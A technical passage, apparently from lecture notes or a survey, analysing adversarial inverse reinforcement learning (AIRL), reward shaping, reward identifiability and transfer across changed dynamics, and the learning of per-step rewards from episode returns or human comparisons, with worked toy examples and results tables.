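3. The formula gives 1/2 only if exp f(s, a) = π(a|s), so f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).
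4. In the maximum entropy model, the log-probability of the demonstrator's action is its soft advantage.

The scores then telescope, and their sum along an episode is the episode's log-probability. Fu and colleagues checked the result on randomly generated tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, where one state had a reward of 1. The unrestricted form of AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function instead of that reward. Some later papers, such as *Hybrid-AIRL*, still call f the learned reward function. The name is accurate in the sense that training on f reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment, but f differs from the reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

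Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, states that the argument assumes the learned policy has matched the demonstrator's and the discriminator is flexible enough to represent the optimum. Even then, the result covers only state-action pairs that the two policies visit. Kang also points out that the soft advantage is not new information. In the corridor, the demonstrator moves right first in 65% of episodes, and log 0.65 is −0.43, so counting actions would produce the same number. Economists who study sequences of choices have long worked from such frequencies. In this plain form, AIRL adds a way to estimate them by interacting with the environment, which helps in states with too few demonstrations to estimate them by counting.

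### AIRL's derivation, line by line

The argument about the end of training does not explain why training should get there. For that, Fu and colleagues argue that each discriminator update follows the gradient of the likelihood. Their derivation runs as follows, with "the model" meaning behaviour that is optimal, in the maximum entropy sense, for the current learned reward:

1. The likelihood gradient is the demonstrations' average of the summed ∇r, minus the same average over the model's trajectories.
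2. Since the return is a sum, each of these averages depends only on how often each pair occurs at each step. Nothing is lost here.
3. Sampling from the model is difficult. The method therefore samples pairs from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy episodes, and weights each pair by the model's frequency divided by the mixture's.
4. The discriminator's gradient has the same shape. It is the demonstrations' average of ∇f, minus the mixture's average of w∇f, where w = exp f / (½ exp f + ½ π).
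5. Multiplying the top and bottom of w by d_π(s), the policy's frequency of visiting the state, turns w into a ratio of pair frequencies, like the weight in step 3. The numerator is d_π(s) × exp f(s, a).

In step 3, the numerator is the model's own frequency, d_model(s) × π_model(a|s). The two numerators are equal if the policy visits each state as often as the model would and exp f equals the model's action probabilities. Neither condition is generally true midway through training.

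The state frequencies differ because AIRL updates the policy only a little in each round. A reward update may make a state attractive that the policy rarely visits. Trajectories drawn from the model would visit that state often, and if the demonstrator's don't, the likelihood gradient would lower the state's reward. AIRL weights the state by the policy's rare visits, so its correction is too weak until the policy visits the state as often as those trajectories do. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this condition, writing that the gradients match when the policy maximises its objective.

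An optimal policy is not sufficient, though. Suppose f is the corridor's true reward and the policy is optimal for it. The policy then behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so the likelihood gradient is zero. But exp f is 1 for both first moves, while π is 0.65 for moving right and 0.35 for staying. The discriminator therefore returns 1/1.65 = 0.61 for moving right and 1/1.35 = 0.74 for staying, but it should return 0.5 for both. Minimizing the loss will change f, even though f is already the true reward.

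The discriminator for whole trajectories doesn't have this problem, because it includes Z as an adjustable constant. One constant is enough when every episode has the same start and length. A discriminator of single pairs needs a separate constant for each state, namely that state's soft value, and AIRL can only represent these constants in f.

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, also object to the denominator. The true mixture contains the demonstrator's pairs, but AIRL's formula replaces them with d_π(s) × exp f. The weights are therefore correct only if the policy already matches the demonstrator, so they conclude that the connection to maximum likelihood "seems rather weak". This objection also applies to the trajectory discriminator of Finn and colleagues, which makes a similar substitution, whereas the mismatch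 in state frequencies comes from judging pairs.

### The stricter theorem

Gleave and Toyer prove that the discriminator's gradient points in the same direction as the likelihood gradient if the task is deterministic and undiscounted, f is already the soft advantage for some reward, and the policy is the soft-optimal policy for that same reward.

The proof uses the telescoping structure. If f is a soft advantage, it equals a reward plus V(s') − V(s), and adding such a term to a reward does not change its soft advantages. The soft advantage computed from f is therefore f again. It follows that the optimal policy is π = exp f, that the discriminator returns 1/2 for every pair, and that every weight w is 1. The discriminator's gradient is then the demonstrations' average of ∇f minus the mixture's plain average. Half of the mixture consists of demonstrations, so what remains is

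½ × (demonstrations' average of ∇f − policy's average of ∇f),

which is half the likelihood gradient.

The theorem and Arenz and Neumann's result are both correct, although only the latter requires the policy to match the demonstrator. Arenz and Neumann ask when the weights are right. In this case the weights are wrong, but the error only halves the gradient and leaves its direction unchanged, so the theorem's conditions are the relevant ones for training.

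The theorem requires f to already be a soft advantage, which is the difficult condition to meet. Gleave and Toyer note that nothing guarantees this at any point during training, so the theorem does not prove convergence. They offer the theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works.

In the corridor, a single update can break the condition. All the theorem's conditions hold at first with f = log ½ for every pair, which is the soft advantage for a reward of zero, and a coin-tossing policy, which is optimal for that reward. The update is one gradient step of size 1 that treats each pair's score as a separate adjustable number. Afterwards, at the second step of the trajectory, the exponentials of the scores add up to 1.04 in cell 2 and 0.96 in cell 1. They must add up to 1 in each cell for f to be a soft advantage, so the theorem no longer applies.

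ASAF (Barde et al.) avoids this part of the problem because the probabilities of its learnable policy always sum to 1.

Gleave and Toyer note that people routinely apply AIRL to discounted tasks, where the discriminator's objective no longer matches the likelihood. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) removes the requirement of deterministic dynamics by learning a transition model, but its version of the theorem still assumes no discounting and an f that is already a soft advantage.

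### Why unfinished scores cannot rank episodes

Barde and colleagues proved that the best f for a fixed policy is log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)). The second term is needed because AIRL's discriminator includes only the π(a|s) part of the policy's density and leaves out d_π(s). The trajectory discriminator of Finn and colleagues includes the whole density, so its f doesn't need this term.

Adding up AIRL's scores therefore gives the demonstrator's log-probability plus an extra term for every state along the way. In the corridor with a coin-tossing policy and a perfect discriminator, the sums are:

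| Trajectory | Demonstrator's log-probability | Sum of AIRL's scores |
|---|---|---|
| right, right | −0.74 | −0.48 |
| right, stay | −1.74 | −1.48 |
| stay, right | −1.74 | −2.10 |
| stay, stay | −1.74 | −2.10 |

The last three trajectories are equally likely, but the scores put "right, stay" well above the other two. If the demonstrator had slightly preferred "stay, right", the scores would have ranked those two in the wrong order. Training the discriminator on more data would not fix this, because it is already perfect for this policy.

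The error comes from counting the same choice more than once. Moving right first raises the score of the first step, and it also leads to cell 2, which the demonstrator visits more often than the agent, so the second step's score rises too. Longer episodes can repeat this many times. For example, an episode might begin with a fork where the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time and the agent 50%, followed by nine steps without any choice. Under the demonstrator, the left and right routes have log-probabilities of −0.11 and −2.30, a gap of 2.2. AIRL's best scores add log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 on each later step of the left route and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 on each later step of the right one. The totals are 5.2 and −16.8, a gap of 22, because the one choice is counted ten times. The left route's total is also above zero, which is impossible for the log-probability of a discrete trajectory.

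In AIRL, the sums of per-step scores over trajectories become log-likelihoods only when the policy's state visits match the demonstrator's. So it isn't safe to use a partly trained model's scores to pick the best of several attempts or to find the weakest demonstrations in a collection. The scores are still useful for improving the policy, because each round of training recalculates them.

### A guarantee that does not use the likelihood

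Arenz and Neumann give AIRL a different justification, which holds throughout training. They show that AIRL reduces the reverse KL divergence between the policy's pair frequencies and the demonstrator's. This divergence averages over the policy's pairs, so it mainly penalises a policy for doing things the demonstrator doesn't do. Maximum likelihood averages over the demonstrations, so it mainly penalises a policy for leaving out things the demonstrator does. Neither penalises a perfect match, but the two can favour different compromises if the policy is too simple to match the demonstrator.

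The proof treats f, including its extra term for state visits, as a fixed reward for the next policy. Any policy with a higher total of this reward plus entropy than the current one also has a smaller reverse divergence from the demonstrator. This result allows large policy updates, unlike the usual theory of adversarial training, but it requires an optimal discriminator for the current policy.

If the coin-tossing agent in the corridor fully optimises the scores in the last table, it overshoots. It moves right first in 78% of episodes, compared with 65% for the demonstrator, because the scores count that move twice. Even so, the reverse divergence, summed over the two steps, falls from 0.155 to 0.074, and the next round of training corrects the overshoot.

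This result explains AIRL's success at imitation better than the likelihood argument does. But it guarantees only that the policy approaches the right frequency for each state-action pair, which is weaker than matching the demonstrator's trajectories.

### What single pairs leave out

*State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) expresses a common view when it describes matching the frequencies of pairs as a way to recover a policy with a similar distribution of trajectories. A task with two steps shows when this fails. At each step the agent goes left (L) or right (R), and the recorded state contains only the step number. An expert plays LL half the time and RR half the time. A policy that tosses a coin at each step plays all four sequences equally often:

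| Trajectory | Expert | Coin-tossing policy | Best output of a trajectory classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| RR | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| LR | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| RL | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

On each step, both the expert and the policy go left exactly half the time. Their state-action marginals match, so the best classifier of single pairs returns ½ for every pair, AIRL's score is always log ½, and training stops. But the policy plays LR or RL half the time, which the expert never does. A classifier of whole trajectories can detect this difference, and KL(expert ‖ policy) is ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = log 2, or about 0.69.

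The difference could matter a lot. Suppose an expert driver passes a traffic cone sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the recording contains only the distance to the cone. Steering left and then right may take the car straight into the cone.

The gap also widens with the horizon, even though the pair frequencies still match perfectly. If the expert repeats one direction for ten steps, the divergence is 9 log 2, or about 6.2, and the coin-tossing policy produces a consistent episode once in 512 attempts on average.

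A trajectory-level loss does not solve the problem if the learned return is a sum of per-step rewards. The scores of LL and RR then always add up to the same total as the scores of LR and RL, so no per-step reward can raise both LL and RR above both LR and RL. The best the maximum entropy model can do is give each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4. The classifier in the table has to score each sequence as a whole, as does any model of an outcome that depends on a combination of steps.

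### When the gap closes

The expert in this example chooses the second action based on the first, which the recorded state does not include. This problem does not arise if the expert is Markov, meaning that its choices depend only on the recorded state. The pair frequencies then determine the expert's policy, since π_E(a|s) is the frequency of the pair divided by the frequency of the state. A policy with the same starting states, dynamics and action probabilities must produce the same distribution of trajectories.

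A non-Markov expert becomes Markov once the state includes enough history. Suppose the second step's state also records the first action. After L, the expert always plays L, and the coin-tossing policy plays L half the time. A classifier of pairs now returns 2/3 for repeating the first action and 0 for switching, as the trajectory classifier does. After training, AIRL's scores for LL are log ½ for the first step and log 1 = 0 for the second. They add up to log ½, the log-probability of LL, so the telescoping sum works again.

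In many physical tasks the state already contains the relevant history. If going left moves a robot to the left, its first action can be inferred from its position on the second step. Intentions are harder to infer from position. Combining demonstrations from several people is likely to cause problems, because each person may have a consistent habit that the recorded state does not identify. If one driver always passes on the left and another always on the right, each driver's behavior can be Markov even though their pooled recordings are not. Adding the driver's identity to the state would solve that case.

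Recording the full history always works in principle, but it loses much of the advantage of judging pairs. With two actions per step, there are 512 possible histories before the tenth action, and the last pair of an episode contains the whole trajectory. The windows that Barde and colleagues tested are a compromise, because a classifier given 200 consecutive steps can detect any dependence within them.

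Judging complete trajectories also makes the policy harder to train. Arenz and Neumann point out that the reward then depends on the whole episode, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms typically assume it depends only on the current state and action. They suggest black-box search instead, which tries changes to the policy and keeps those that raise the episode's score.

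## Why a per-step reward can fail in a changed environment

Training on AIRL's plain score reproduces the expert's behaviour in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. People often also want to use the same inferred reward to retrain a robot when it has to work in a rearranged room or with a damaged leg. A soft advantage is badly suited to this because it measures how good an action was given where that action led in the original environment, so it keeps rewarding the expert's old choices after they stop working.

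### A wall that moves

Suppose four cells form a loop in the order start, left, goal, right. On the first step the agent goes left or right from the start. On the second it goes forward, towards the goal, or stays where it is. On the third and last step it has no choice. The true reward depends only on the cell and is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. During the demonstrations a wall separates the right cell from the goal, so going forward from the right cell has no effect.

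One of the four routes has a return of 1 and the others have 0, as in the three-cell corridor, so the soft advantages are the same numbers as before. Going left scores −0.43 and going right −1.05. Going forward from the left cell scores −0.31 and staying there −1.31, while both actions in the right cell score −0.69. Now the wall moves to the other side, between the left cell and the goal:

| Route | Sum of AIRL's scores | True return, wall on the right | True return, wall on the left |
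|---|---|---|---|
| left, forward | −0.74 | 1 | 0 |
| left, stay | −1.74 | 0 | 0 |
| right, forward | −1.74 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay | −1.74 | 0 | 0 |

Each score is for a particular cell and action, so the scores stay the same when the wall moves. A new maximum entropy agent trained on them goes left and pushes against the wall in 47.5% of episodes. It reaches the goal in only 17.5% of episodes, compared with 47.5% if it had trained on the true reward. An agent that simply maximises the score never reaches the goal.

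Fu and colleagues make the same point with an agent that moves back and forth between a hub and one of two rooms. Leaving the good room gives a reward of 1, and leaving the bad one gives −1. The best policy stays the same if the agent gets the reward when it picks a door instead. But if the doors swap rooms, an agent that maximizes this door-based reward will visit the bad room forever.

### Potential shaping

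Both examples involve potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. The added terms telescope, so all trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same total. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policy, whatever the dynamics. Apart from rescaling, it is the only change to a reward with that guarantee. The soft advantage is the true reward shaped with the soft value as the potential.

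Shaping is guaranteed to be harmless under all dynamics only if it uses the potential of the state that the agent actually reaches. The shaped reward failed in the loop because AIRL's plain score depends on the state and action alone, so it still uses the potential of the state that the action led to before the environment changed. If we recompute the scores with the old potential but the new next states, going forward from the left cell now leads nowhere and scores 0 − 1.31 = −1.31, and going forward from the right cell scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The route "right, forward" then totals −0.74 and the other three routes each total −1.74, which is the correct ranking.

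Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. An entangled reward also encodes facts about the old dynamics.

Making the reward a function of the next state is not enough to disentangle it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such a reward can take any value on impossible transitions. With the wall on the right, no demonstration contains a move from the right cell into the goal, so a flexible network could give that move any score.

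### The ambiguity also exists for whole episodes

A trajectory-level loss would not have prevented the failure. In the old loop, the returns under AIRL's scores and under the true reward differ by the same amount on every route, log Z, or 1.74, so the loss is the same for both. Splitting the loss into steps does change which of the equivalent rewards a method finds. Guided cost learning, which uses a trajectory-level loss, can end at any of them, depending on its network and its penalties. AIRL's plain discriminator has a single optimum on the state-action pairs it is trained on, the soft advantage, so successful training always produces an entangled reward.

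Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much a policy leaves open. For a maximum entropy expert with policy π, the possible rewards are

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s') over next states),

where v can be any function of the state. Whichever v we choose becomes the soft value under that reward. Setting v to zero gives log π, which is AIRL's plain score. Under that reward, an agent with no interest in the future would act just like the expert, because the reward already contains all of the expert's foresight.

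This leaves one free number per state. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward has 64 values. The policy gives three independent probabilities per state, 48 in all, so 16 values stay undetermined however many demonstrations there are. A reward that depends only on the state has just 16 values, so restricting the reward to states can remove the ambiguity.

### AIRL's state-only form

Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two learned functions:

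f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The discriminator still needs f to match the soft advantage, and h gives it a place to put the shaping. After training, a new agent uses g alone. The theorem says that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value plus a constant. The proof is short:

1. At the optimum, f is the soft advantage, r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).
2. Setting the two formulas equal and collecting terms gives [g(s) − r(s)] − [h(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')].
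3. The left side depends only on s. The right side must therefore be the same for every state that the agent can reach from s in one step.
4. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, V − h is the same everywhere. It follows that h is V plus a constant and g is r plus a constant.

Conversely, when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

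A trajectory-level method can also be restricted to a state-only reward. Fu and colleagues restricted GAN-GCL this way in their experiments, and they say it could presumably learn a disentangled reward.

### When the conditions fail

The theorem assumes that the true reward does not depend on actions, but many tasks penalize effort or fuel use. Suppose each forward move in the loop carries a penalty of half a point. In the left cell, a state-only reward can reproduce the effect of this penalty by valuing the goal at 0.5 instead of 1. If the goal in a new environment is three forward moves away, the penalties total 1.5 and the trip is not worthwhile, but an agent trained on the state-only reward would still go, because it gets 0.5 at the goal and no penalty for moving. In the right cell, staying and going forward lead to the same place, so no state-only reward can explain why the expert prefers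 to stay. Cao and colleagues give a test for this kind of mismatch. A state-only explanation exists only if a single function v satisfies one equation for every state and action.

Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment doesn't change between training and testing. On the imitation benchmark of Fu and colleagues, the state-only form scored 891.9 on Half-Cheetah, while the form that also includes actions scored 1839.8. The gap was smaller on Ant, at 1089.3 against 1238.6.

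Random dynamics cause a different problem. Suppose one action reaches the goal 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their soft advantages differ, but f depends only on the old state and the new one, so it gives both actions the same score whenever they succeed. Gleave and Toyer note that in such cases there may be no function of the two states that equals the soft advantage. The obstacle is the form of AIRL's discriminator, and the demonstrations may still contain enough information to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that they do if the states are linked and each state has as many independent actions as possible next states, which is true of the two actions here.

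The chain of comparisons in step 4 requires the states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them from some third state in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In a cycle of two states, A always leads to B and B to A, so they are not linked. With γ = 0.9, we can add 0.9 to the reward in A and subtract 1 from the reward in B without affecting behaviour, because the changes cancel on every round trip from A. If the environment later changed so that the agent could stay put, an agent using the altered reward would stay in A, even if the true reward were 0.5 higher in B.

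A grid on which every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell has the same flaw. If we colour the cells like a checkerboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. Cells of the same colour are linked to each other but not to cells of the other colour, so reward can shift between the colours undetected. Adding a "stay" action links all the cells, as does letting the agent stay in place when it tries to move off the edge.

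The loop also fails this condition, since its states include the number of steps left. With the wall on the right, both actions in the right cell lead to the same state. A learned reward could therefore subtract 2 in that cell on the second step and add 2 back on the third. This makes no difference in the old loop. In the new one, going right and then forward loses 2 and earns 1 at the goal, but the 2 is never added back, so the agent avoids the goal.

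Requiring a cell to have the same reward on every step rules this out. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that, with a fixed horizon and deterministic dynamics, this requirement can determine a reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions. An expert has less future reward to consider as the end approaches, so comparing early and late behaviour separates immediate reward from future reward. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics. In one of their examples, with three states and cycles of two and three steps, a horizon of seven is enough.

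It is unclear how often real tasks meet the condition. Fu and colleagues state that all their test environments meet it, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo robots or Atari games do. Cao and colleagues add that links between states are not enough when the next state is random. For example, if there is only one action and it can lead to any state, every state is linked to every other, but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward.

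The last condition is that training reaches the global optimum, which is not guaranteed. Until the agent visits each state as often as the expert does, the best f contains the extra term for state visits that Barde and colleagues derived. This term depends only on the state, so if the other conditions hold, all of it ends up in g. If the agent chose its actions by coin toss, the left cell's reward would be 0.26 too high and the right cell's 0.36 too low. An agent trained on this g after the wall moved would have a reason to take the old route, even though g does not depend on actions.

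Fu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the reward at the end of training fits only the latest policy's behaviour and is hard to optimise from scratch. They kept old samples in the discriminator's training data partly to reduce this problem. It also occurred with guided cost learning in the pouring task.

### The first transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested the state-only form in three settings. In each, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another.

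On the smallest tasks, which were randomly generated with 16 states, the unrestricted form had recovered a shaped advantage. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. After the researchers drew new transitions, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the state-action reward was only slightly better than random.

In the second setting, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the target consistently. The state-action rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

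The third setting changed the agent's body. The researchers learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. To move forwards, the ant now had to turn its body and crawl with its hind legs. These are average scores over five runs:

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
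| State-only reward from GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy from the healthy ant, unchanged | −58.8 |

State-only AIRL was the only imitation method that moved the ant forwards, though it scored well under half of what the true reward achieved. GAN-GCL's two scores are nearly equal, so removing actions from its reward made almost no difference. But GAN-GCL had already done badly on the healthy ant, so we cannot tell from this test whether its reward would transfer if it had learned the original task. The experiment therefore supports the state-only restriction for AIRL but gives little evidence about trajectory-level losses.

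### The dispute over entropy

Later studies often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and several of these studies had replaced its original reinforcement learning algorithm with SAC, which needs less experience. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor transfer to SAC, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. They prove that the recovered state-only reward then contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, which in its standard form maximises reward alone, and using SAC only to train the new policy.

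The experiments covered five transfers with mazes and ants, including one where the ant's legs doubled in length. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

The theoretical explanation is less convincing. The proof assumes that the expert maximised reward alone while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. If the expert also had an entropy bonus, as the maximum entropy model assumes, the entropy term would appear on both sides and cancel. Fu and colleagues used an entropy bonus in their maze experiment, and the reward they learned transferred. The problem may be a mismatch between expert and learner, or the way SAC reuses old data.

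Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the linked-states condition with an algebraic one. Let P be the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states, and I the identity matrix. They require the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states. Any environment in which the expert can get from every state to every other meets this requirement. The checkerboard grid also meets it, but the grid's reward is still ambiguous, so the rank condition can't replace the original one.

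Another approach keeps actions in the reward and restricts the potential instead. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bases the potential on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions have on its next state. The reward can then penalize actions, but the method replaces the assumption that reward depends only on state with an assumption about the potential.

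### Watching the expert in several environments

More varied demonstrations can substitute for a restriction on the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant, even if it depends on actions, when the two environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount rates. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are too similar. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can change it in the same way. For the same setting, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a rank condition that tests whether any two given sets of dynamics are different enough to identify the reward.

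With finite data, a learned reward may fail to transfer even when the rank condition holds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct two environments with two states each, where the expert wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however small that effect is. But the expert acts almost at random in both environments, so a reward with the sign reversed fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment where actions matter, the reversed reward leads to very poor behaviour.

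Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much the environments differ by the angles between the sets of reward changes that go undetected in each. A reward learned from two sufficiently different environments is guaranteed to transfer approximately to any dynamics, while a reward learned from one environment has that guarantee only for small changes in the dynamics.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their algorithm first has the expert demonstrate in each available environment, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the other comes from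 aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

They tested several methods on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The losses below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better:

| Method | Ten training environments, all about equally different | Ten training environments, unevenly different |
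|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative environment each time (no first round) | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a direct copy of the expert's actions, which weakens the usual argument for inferring a reward. With several environments, the inferred reward was far better when the environments were all about equally different. Choosing the environments well mattered most when some differed more than others. Villin and colleagues used tasks small enough to solve exactly and leave larger ones to future work.

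In a further test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations when it chose the most informative maze each time as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no ordinary cell was worth more than another.

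## Splitting a whole-episode judgement into per-step rewards

Another family of methods keeps one judgement per episode or clip, whereas AIRL copies an episode's label onto each of its state-action pairs. These methods predict the score as a sum of per-step rewards, and after training the agent receives the reward for each step separately. They need no partition function because the labels already give the quality of each episode.

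### Fitting returns

If each recorded episode comes with its return R, the simplest loss is the squared error

Σ over episodes of (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)².

Suppose that the reward depends only on the action and that each episode has two steps. A then B returns 3, A then C returns 1, and C then B returns 2. The only rewards that fit exactly are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. If training starts with zero for every action, the squared-error loss is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Each episode raises the rewards of both its actions equally, in proportion to its error. B appears in the episodes with errors of 3 and 2, so its total increase is proportional to 5, compared with 4 for A and 3 for C. Since each label covers a whole episode, the individual rewards can be worked out only because each action is paired with different actions across episodes.

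Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use this loss to convert data with whole-episode rewards into data with per-step rewards. They fit per-step rewards on half of the episodes, use them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and pass the result to any offline algorithm that expects a reward at every step. With suitable data, the conversion increases the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon.

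### Comparing episodes or clips

People find it hard to score an episode, so many methods ask them which of two episodes is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used for their clips, turns the difference between the two summed rewards into the probability that a person prefers one episode over the other. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the person's actual choice.

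With the rewards above, A then B scores 3 and C then B scores 2, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't. When someone prefers the first, the gradient raises the reward of each of its steps by 0.27 and lowers the reward of each step in the other by 0.27. B occurs in both, so its two changes cancel, and the comparison gives information only about A relative to C.

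Christiano and colleagues compared the two losses using a program that supplied the true total reward of each clip. On simulated robots, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither loss was consistently better.

They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any answer therefore never falls below 5%, so one careless answer can add at most 3 units of loss, however large the predicted difference. With 700 human comparisons per task, the learned rewards trained simulated robots nearly as well as the true reward.

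### What the length of a clip trades

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand what they were looking at, but beyond that point, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew this way, one to two seconds. Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. Using clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

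Short segments also narrow down which steps deserve the credit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories but acknowledges that this may cause credit assignment problems, which shorter segments would resolve.

Long clips have another drawback when people choose between two of them. If one clip is better by 0.1 per step, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose it 73% of the time at 10 steps and practically always at 100. At 100 steps, their choices therefore show which clip is better but hardly anything about how much better it is. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyse the same effect for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Cutting an episode into more segments helps much more with such labels than with labels that give each segment's total reward, where it helps very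 little.

A clip can also be so short that the person judging it has to guess what led up to it and what will follow. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback failed to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Suppose that action A is always followed by B in the data, and that every episode containing the pair returns 1. Rewards for A and B of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, ½ and ½, or 10 and −9 all fit perfectly. For a policy that does A and then C, which is worth nothing, these splits predict returns of 1, 0, ½ and 10. More episodes containing both A and B cannot show which split is right, but a single episode with A and without B would. Jia and colleagues describe the general problem that a small error on episodes from the policy that produced the data need not mean a small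 error for a different policy.

Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on why B always follows A. If the environment forces it, no policy can separate them, and moving reward between them has no effect unless the environment changes. If the people who supplied the data only did B next out of habit, a new policy can do A without B and collect reward that A alone does not merit.

Other changes to the reward differ in whether the labels reveal them and whether they matter:

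| Change to the reward | Do return labels reveal it? | Do comparisons of equal-length clips reveal it? | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move reward from A to B, where B must follow | no | only if a clip separates them | no, in the same environment |
| Move reward from A to B, where B followed by habit | no | only if a clip separates them | yes |
| Add a constant to every step | yes | no | only if episodes vary in length |
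| Double every reward | yes | yes, if the choices are noisy | no |

The constant that caused trouble in the early-termination tasks did so again when *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) fitted summed rewards to comparisons. Without a correction for the constant, those rewards performed catastrophically in grids where episodes could end.

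The same paper shows that comparisons can be too consistent to reveal which action is better. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But someone who always picks the clip with the higher total will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Occasional mistakes provide the missing information, because people make more of them when the difference between totals is small, but it may take many comparisons to extract it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the safe clip to the winning one about once in 8,100 comparisons for a prize of 9 and once in 60,000 for a prize of 11.

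### Methods that redistribute a return

Some methods try to split the return so that learning is easier. One way to tell them apart is by how they resolve the A-then-B tie.

RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return from the part of the episode seen so far. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. In the three-cell corridor, a coin-tossing agent reaches the goal a quarter of the time, so an accurate prediction starts at 0.25. It rises to 0.5 after a first move to the right and to 1 at the goal, so the first move is rewarded immediately with 0.25 and the second with 0.5. Moving right and then staying gives rewards of 0.25 and −0.5, and staying first gives −0.25 and then 0. Every trajectory's total is its true return minus 0.25, so the best policy doesn't change.

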